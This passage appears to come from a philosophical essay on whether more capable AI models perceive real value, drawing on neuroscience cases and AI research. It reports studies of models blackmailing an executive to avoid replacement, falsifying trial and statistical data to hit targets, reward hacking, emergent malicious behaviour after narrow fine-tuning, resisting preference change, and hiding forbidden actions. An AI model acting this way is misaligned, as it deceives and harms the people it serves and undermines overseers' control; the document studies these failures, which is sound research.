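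Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how sensible people behave, and published the results in 1991. They asked him to suggest ways of handling awkward social situations and to predict what would happen next, and they interviewed him about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after coming up with plenty of good options, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

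Damasio thought that such patients know but don't feel. Normally, a bad option feels bad before we have finished reasoning about it, and he thought EVR had lost these feelings. In Oddie's terms, EVR kept his value beliefs but lost many of the value appearances that should have gone with them, and his high intelligence did not restore them.

Alternatively, the right option may have appeared good to EVR during the tests, when someone had set out the problem for him, but failed to hold his attention in the confusion of ordinary life. His choices also harmed him more than anyone else, so his case is better evidence about prudence than about morality.

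EVR had also lived for 35 years with an undamaged brain, and he may have learned what he knew about value with the help of feelings he later lost. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Both scored normally on intelligence tests, but they lied and stole and, unlike EVR, reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas. So people may need value appearances to acquire many of their value beliefs, even if they can keep those beliefs after losing the appearances.

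This supports part of Railton's idea, because it suggests that seeing value and knowing about it have a common source. But it also suggests that neither depends on the abilities that intelligence tests measure, since these two people seem to have had little of either and still scored normally. Two cases can't establish much, and a machine might learn from books what they failed to learn from the people around them.

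### Psychopathy

Both sides appeal to psychopaths. In popular culture the psychopath is brilliant and calculating, and knows that murder is wrong but doesn't care. If that were typical, a person could easily be intelligent without being sensitive to ethics. Railton replies that real psychopaths have serious problems with attention and self-control, and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others, so they find it hard to stick to long-term plans. He takes this as suggestive evidence that being unable to respond properly to ethical features makes a person worse at general problem-solving.

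Studies comparing psychopathy with intelligence give little support to either side. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined the results of many studies in 2019 and found a correlation of about −0.07. Psychopaths therefore score slightly lower on intelligence tests on average, but differences in one trait account for only about 0.5% of the differences in the other (the correlation squared). In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues had found no consistent relation across 48 samples.

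These results count against the idea of the psychopath as a genius. They also make it hard to believe that losing ethical sensitivity seriously impairs the kind of intelligence the tests measure. Railton could say that he means a broader kind of intelligence, which includes making sensible plans and contributing to shared knowledge, and psychopaths may be much worse at those. But a machine could have good self-control and foresight without caring about anybody, because engineers can improve its planning directly. In people, poor planning and not caring about others may go together only because they involve the same parts of the brain.

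### How moral reasoning changes with capability

Researchers can compare AI models of very different capability on the same moral problems. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, some from everyday life and some about an AI acting on its own. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to list what a good discussion of each dilemma should include or avoid, which produced 23,018 criteria. Another AI model then checked which criteria each tested model's reasoning met.

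The models that were best at other things did not score highest, though they should have if moral reasoning came with general intelligence. The scores had almost no correlation with performance in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, or with how much users liked the models (correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216). The largest model in a family did not usually do best, and in three families, including Claude 4, the smallest did.

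Length explains part of this. Smaller models tend to spell out more of their reasoning, so they have more chances to meet a criterion. When Chiu and colleagues corrected for this, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. The criteria were also very demanding. High-quality analyses written by philosophers for 30 dilemmas averaged only about 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. A middling score therefore doesn't prove poor moral reasoning.

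Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the criteria made the models look worse than they are. They asked the models to write their own lists of criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Lists from four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, although those models had scored only 53% to 58% when asked to write an ordinary analysis.

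They also noticed that many of the philosophers' criteria demanded one particular line of argument, which was against the benchmark's rules. After they had 44% of the criteria rewritten to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to propose the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review it, and they were also testing both models. More general criteria are also easier to meet, so the rewritten test may not distinguish good moral reasoning from excellent. Still, their results suggest that a language model learns to recognise the main moral considerations in a dilemma quite early and that making it larger adds little. This is good news for anyone who wants AI models to know what matters, but it doesn't help premise 4 much, because premise 4 requires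 each increase in capability to bring the machine closer to real value.

Where researchers have found steady improvement with size, it has been slow. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages and whether they were crossing legally. For each model, Takemoto measured how strongly each factor influenced its choices and compared the results with those of the millions of people who had answered similar questions online. The distance D between a model and the human average fell with the model's size S roughly as

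D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance D by about a fifth, because 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially if they were small.

But Takemoto measured agreement with people, and a realist thinks people can be wrong. The nine factors included the victims' social status and physical fitness. If the public would rather save a fit person than an unfit one, a model that comes to share this preference hasn't obviously learned anything about the value of their lives.

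None of these studies tests whether anything appears good or bad to a model. A model could list every consideration in a dilemma and rank them as a philosopher would, the way EVR answered Saver and Damasio's questions.

### Models that call an act wrong and do it

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, describes an experiment with 16 models from several developers. Each model managed the email at an invented company, and in the best-known version it was told to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that day with a system that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that honest persuasion wouldn't work and that the model couldn't reach anyone else in time.

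Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical before they went ahead. No model behaved this way when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic adds that the models generally preferred ethical means when these were available, and that Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

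*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 12 models on office tasks with performance targets. In one task, a model had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 patients in the records were eligible. Another 25 had a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. The model decided without evidence that these results were probably typing errors and replaced them with lower ones. Across 40 such scenarios, each in two versions, the rate of deliberate misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

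Afterwards, Li and colleagues showed each model a record of what it had done and asked it to rate the conduct. Overall, the models rated their own misconduct as unethical in 247 of 298 cases, or about 83%. This is less striking than a confession, because each model was judging a finished record against a written scale. It may not have thought about the ethics at all while working towards the target.

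Results from two pairs of models, each pair from a single family, suggest that a larger model can be better at recognising its misconduct without being better at avoiding it, though the numbers are small. The larger of two open models from OpenAI condemned 26 of its 29 violations, while the smaller condemned 14 of its 23. But the larger model misbehaved more often, in 36% of runs against 29%. Of the two Qwen models from Alibaba, the larger was better at recognising its misconduct and also committed less of it.

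We can't tell from these models' behaviour alone which of several explanations is right. They may be like EVR and know what is wrong without its appearing wrong to them. Blackmail may instead have appeared bad to a model while losing its goal appeared worse, as stealing bread may seem bad to a starving man who steals it anyway. Or nothing may appear good or bad to these models, and they may write "this is unethical" only because their training makes them likely to.

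One of Li and colleagues' comparisons bears on how accurate such appearances would be. In two scenarios, the models had to analyse experimental results that fell short of a statistical threshold. They falsified the results in about 67% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in under 5% when preparing an application to renew a grant. Faking data is about equally dishonest in both cases. If the models did what appeared best to them, how bad dishonesty appeared depended heavily on the kind of document they were writing.

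Claude Opus 4.7 behaved properly in all 80 of its runs, so a capable model can both recognise that an act is wrong and avoid it. It is less clear that capability is the reason, because some of the other models were also among the most capable available and behaved much worse. Li and colleagues suspect that how well a model recognises its own misconduct depends more on how its developers trained it than on how capable it is.

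## How training sets what a model favours

A language model starts out with no preferences. Its developers train it in stages, and by the end it reliably chooses some outcomes over others. If premise 4 is true of such models, goodness must affect their training at some stage, or the models must work out what is good despite that training.

### From text to preferences

The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program adjusts the model's settings to make the word that comes next more probable. Suppose a text says "Beating the dog was cruel". If training raises the probability of "cruel" from 5% to 50%, the model's error on that word (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) falls from about 3.0 to about 0.7. If the writer had called the beating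 "necessary" instead, training would have made that word more probable in the same way.

After pretraining, a model has no settled preferences, since it can continue either a saint's diary or a murderer's. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train it on a much smaller set of examples, usually conversations in which an assistant answers a user well. The model still learns by predicting words, but the words are now mostly the assistant's, so it learns to answer as that assistant would.

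Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Morality first?* (Sharadin, 2024) describes. People rate some of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. AI models can do some of the rating too. Developers may also write down the principles they want training to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have.

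Goodness could affect a model through the people involved in any of these stages. If Oddie is right that the goodness of kindness makes people want to be kind, it also affects what they write about kindness, how they rate a kind answer and which principles they write down. A model that learned from all this would be responding to goodness indirectly. Someone watching a football match on television does see the goals, but better eyesight wouldn't show her anything the cameras missed. Similarly, a more capable model might get a clearer view only of what people think is good.

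Sharadin makes a similar point about human feedback, which he says works only as well as the raters judge value. He contrasts a machine that can weigh things with one that can acquire any view about how heavy they are. Human feedback produces the second kind, since it teaches a model whatever the raters think about morality.

A model might also work out for itself that slavery is wrong, for instance by noticing that a society condemns cruelty but keeps slaves. Training then strengthens or weakens this conclusion, depending on whether the raters like it. If the rater is another AI model, its own conclusions can influence what the new model favours, but its standards also came from training.

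### Skill at earning almost any reward

Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind can't have or acquire certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals. He thinks reinforcement learning suggests the opposite. Engineers can choose more or less any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as trivial as a video game score.

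Reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, illustrates his argument. Systems that play video games often find a loophole that lets them score without playing properly. Some circle indefinitely because this keeps earning points. They may be better than any human at collecting points, but this skill doesn't make them stop.

A system of this kind has information about little except its game, so it may have no way to discover that the circling is pointless. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If not, a system's broad ability would limit which rewards it could have been trained on, and so indirectly which goals it could have. He adds that rewards must come often enough for a system to learn from them, and that his argument may not apply to systems trained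 in other ways.

Such limits might not favour good goals. Suppose engineers could produce a broadly capable system only by rewarding success at thousands of different tasks. They couldn't then reward it only for making paperclips, but one of the tasks could easily be selling people insurance they don't need. Engineers could also give the system its broad abilities first and change what it favours later. Language models already learn much of what they know in pretraining, before anyone fine-tunes them to be helpful.

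Dung uses "goal" to mean only a pattern in a system's behaviour, so his argument applies even to machines to which nothing seems good. It bears on premise 4 only if rewards also shape how good things seem to a system.

### Preferences that become more alike

If models came to perceive real value as they became more capable, we would expect their preferences to become more consistent and more similar to one another's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found both trends. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the answer.

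They then looked for numbers that would explain each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>x</sub>, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

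This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

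None of this shows that the rankings are accurate. A larger model might choose more consistently only because it has less noise, and we can't detect a bias from its choices alone.

The more capable two models were, the more alike their rankings tended to be, even when the models came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that their preferences converged because the models were trained on much of the same text. That would make the similarity weaker evidence that more capable models see what is good.

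Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. This is welcome, but we can't tell from it whether they perceive that coercion is bad or have picked up the disapproval of it in what people write.

Mistakes that the models share with people would be more revealing, and the results on money and time may contain one. Mazeika and colleagues offered the models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. The larger the model, the better a hyperbolic curve tended to fit its choices, and people's choices tend to follow such a curve too. On this curve, a sum A after n months seems to be worth

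A / (1 + kn)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.1. Then $1,500 in ten months seems to be worth only $750, so $1,000 now looks better. If both payments are fifty months further off, they seem to be worth about $214 and $167, so the $1,500 looks better. Someone with these preferences will decide to wait for the larger sum and then change her mind as the smaller one gets close.

This seems to be the same sort of mistake as wanting to see the dentist and then losing the desire on the morning of the appointment, unless the delay makes payment less certain. Larger models fit this human pattern better, as they would if they were learning regularities in what people write. If they were coming to perceive value more accurately, we might expect them to lose the habit. This is only one habit, though, and it concerns money, which isn't valuable in itself.

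Mazeika and colleagues also compared how much models cared about different groups. For each group, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants. Their results imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

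The logarithmic curve often fitted the choices very well, which is troubling in itself, because on such a curve going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the first step involves 90 lives and the second 900. A realist who thinks every life has the same value should conclude that these preferences contain large illusions about both nationality and numbers.

Larger models were also less willing to accept outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed. A model would have the same reason to protect a mistaken preference as a correct one, so this would be reassuring only if the models had found out what is good.

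### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow subject can change what it favours in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct advice or secure code did not have this effect.

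Six thousand examples are very few compared with GPT-4o's earlier training data, and they probably removed little of its knowledge. So engineers can change what a broadly capable model favours without retraining it from scratch. This suggests that the model's abilities don't prevent its preferences from changing, but it doesn't answer Dung's open question, because the model had already acquired those abilities.

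A realist might still find this encouraging. Insecure code, dangerous car advice and bank robbery seem to have nothing in common except that they are bad. Perhaps the model had detected a real property they share, so training it on one bad thing made it favour the others. Wang and colleagues got a similar result without examples to copy, using reinforcement learning in which OpenAI o3-mini received only a score that was higher for worse answers. They think training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

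When they looked for this representation, they found something more like a character. They broke the model's activations down into about 2.1 million features and compared these before and after the harmful training. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features represented sarcasm or satire. Before answering, some reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona.

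The model may have learned from books and websites what villains are like, and training on bad answers may have made it more likely to act like one. It would then suggest both insecure code and bank robbery because a villain would suggest both. A realist can answer that writers create convincing villains because they can see what is bad, but the model still came to favour bad things. On Oddie's theory, to perceive something only as bad is to be averse to it. So either the training gave the model a very large illusion, in which bad things appeared good, or its representation of badness was never an appearance of value in his sense.

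A later study, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), reports that training on insecure code made answers worse in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. The effect varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations when it reads a question before the harmful training can help predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

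A model's answers can also depend on the wording around a question. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on insecure code misbehaved more often when the prompt included a programming template. A programming template has no bearing on what someone should do about an unhappy marriage, so a model that gave worse answers when one was present was responding to the prompt's resemblance to its training data.

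Wang and colleagues also reversed the misbehaviour. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model had behaved well before it was trained on 6,000 bad examples, and restoring old preferences may be easier than creating new ones, which could explain why so few good examples were enough. To test whether goodness attracts models more strongly than badness does, researchers would need to start with a model whose earlier training had been consistently bad.

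A model's preferences may also start to change before its behaviour does. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the model still passed the behavioural tests, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active.

### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed people in Anthropic's experiments. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and that when a model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably including a lot of science fiction. As evidence, they reported that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

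Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%. The AI behaved correctly in both sets of examples, but the second set also gave good reasons for the behaviour.

Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked even better for their size. The AI isn't tempted to do anything itself, so these examples are quite unlike the tests. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of resisted temptations. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced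 the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The results are what we might expect if the models were learning what makes blackmail wrong. A child who has learned only not to take biscuits may still take sweets, while one who understands why stealing is wrong will leave both alone. But a bad reason can also apply to new cases. If someone was watching, a child who thinks stealing is wrong only because thieves get caught would leave the sweets alone too.

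An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) shows how much depends on the reasons a model happens to read. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given exactly the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. If there is a fact about what is good, at least one of the models must be mistaken where those values conflict, so the fine-tuning alone didn't lead both models to that fact.

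Kutasov and colleagues also let a model's own judgement influence its training. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then revised it to fit the constitution more closely. The rate of misconduct after training was about 1% with the revision and 19% without it. So a model can improve on its first drafts and learn from the result. But Anthropic wrote the standard that Claude used, and Claude might have revised the drafts just as skilfully to fit a worse one.

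When the researchers instead chose examples using scores from the model Anthropic used at the time to predict human preferences, the results were worse than with the simple examples of resisting temptation. They think this model, like Claude itself, judged such situations poorly.

Good behaviour doesn't always spread in this way. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on imitations of the tests improved its test results but not its conduct on separate checks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also says that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

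Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more optimistic results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could tell which changes were improvements because they could measure each fault with public tests, and nobody has such a test for value in general.

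When a model learns a lesson about value in one setting, the lesson often fails to carry over to others. This would be puzzling if capable models perceived value, because a model that saw why deception is bad in one setting should see that it is bad in others. The failures are easier to explain if the model is learning which behaviour goes with which kind of prompt. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people can be inconsistent too. An accountant who is scrupulously honest at work may lie to his wife, and we wouldn't infer that he doesn't know what is wrong with lying.

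### Values other than moral ones

Most attempts to teach values to AI concentrate on moral values, which Sharadin calls Morality First. Tea, jokes and music can also be good, and he finds it odd that developers leave them until later. Premise 4 covers these goods because it requires the AI to judge correctly how good every option is. A model that had learned only about harm and fairness might judge blackmail accurately but be unable to tell whether a life with music is better than one without it.

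Sharadin thinks Morality First would make sense given three assumptions, and he doubts all of them. One is that morality is more important than other kinds of value. But Sharadin doesn't think you should always refuse to do something slightly disrespectful that might improve your life enormously. Moral failures also aren't always the most dangerous, since a machine that didn't care whether its beliefs were true could do terrible damage without any moral failing.

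Another assumption is that the methods that teach a machine about moral value would also teach it about other values. Sharadin compares this to expecting a thermometer to measure air pressure, which is related to temperature but takes a different ability to detect. Written descriptions of what people did and what happened next may be good for teaching morality, but what makes a painting beautiful is harder to convey in writing. Some values may even require direct experience, as one might have to taste chocolate to appreciate how delicious it is. Johnston similarly holds that someone who had never been charmed by anything could not know what charm is.

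The last assumption is that different kinds of value interact mostly by outweighing one another. If so, a machine could learn about moral value separately and fit the rest in later. Sharadin thinks separate training could distort what a machine learns about value. For example, a joke's cruelty may be part of what makes it unfunny, so a machine that had learned about cruelty and humour separately might rate the joke as cruel but very funny.

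He also warns, much as Bostrom did with hedonium, that perfect moral sensitivity might not make a machine safe. Under the correct moral theory, enormous numbers of future people might matter far more than anyone alive now.

### Models that have read nothing about morality

All the language models in these experiments were trained on a great deal of moral writing, so their preferences can't show that they learned what is good independently of that writing. A more direct test would be to train several models without any moral writing, make them increasingly capable, and see whether they reached the same ethical conclusions, since shared moral text couldn't explain that agreement.

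People who accept the orthogonality thesis could still expect some convergence. Suppose that slave owners tell a machine to improve human wellbeing. If there are facts about what wellbeing is, the machine might discover that slavery is incompatible with it. Its final goal wouldn't change, but it would understand that goal better than the people who gave it. This wouldn't help with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, because it already understands that goal.

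The test would be very hard to run. Removing sermons and books on ethics wouldn't be enough, because moral judgements are everywhere in novels, newspapers and histories, and even in single words such as "betray" and "generous". A model trained only on mathematics and physics would avoid most of these judgements, but it would also learn almost nothing about people. If it made no judgement about cruelty, that might be only because it lacked the concept of suffering.

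Careful filtering might not work either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that deleting the fine-tuning examples that seem to cause an unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly badly. In one case, having a different AI model write the answers to a small set of prompts stopped the fine-tuned model from blackmailing, but deleting those prompts did not. They still don't know exactly which features of the remaining data transmit such behaviour. Pretraining data is far larger, so it would be even harder to be sure that nothing about morality was left in it.

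Researchers would also have to find out what the model had concluded. They couldn't ask it whether cruelty is wrong if its training data had never included the word "wrong", and teaching it the word with examples would reintroduce the moral data they had tried to remove. They could observe its choices instead, but if they had used reinforcement learning to make it capable, those choices would partly reflect the rewards.

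A less drastic test would keep the moral writing but take all of it from a society that accepted slavery, leaving out anything by slavery's opponents. Researchers could then see whether more capable models were more likely to reject slavery. This would be easier to run, but a model might reject slavery just by applying what the writers said about cruelty to a case they had ignored. That would be impressive moral reasoning, but it might have little to do with perceiving value.

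Even if models trained without any moral data all came to favour cooperation, the reason might be that it helps them get what they want, whatever that is. It would be stronger evidence that they see what is good if they gave up something they wanted to relieve the pain of a creature that could never help or harm them, and nothing in their training had rewarded this. If they didn't help, Johnston could reply that they lacked the feelings needed to see that pain is bad.
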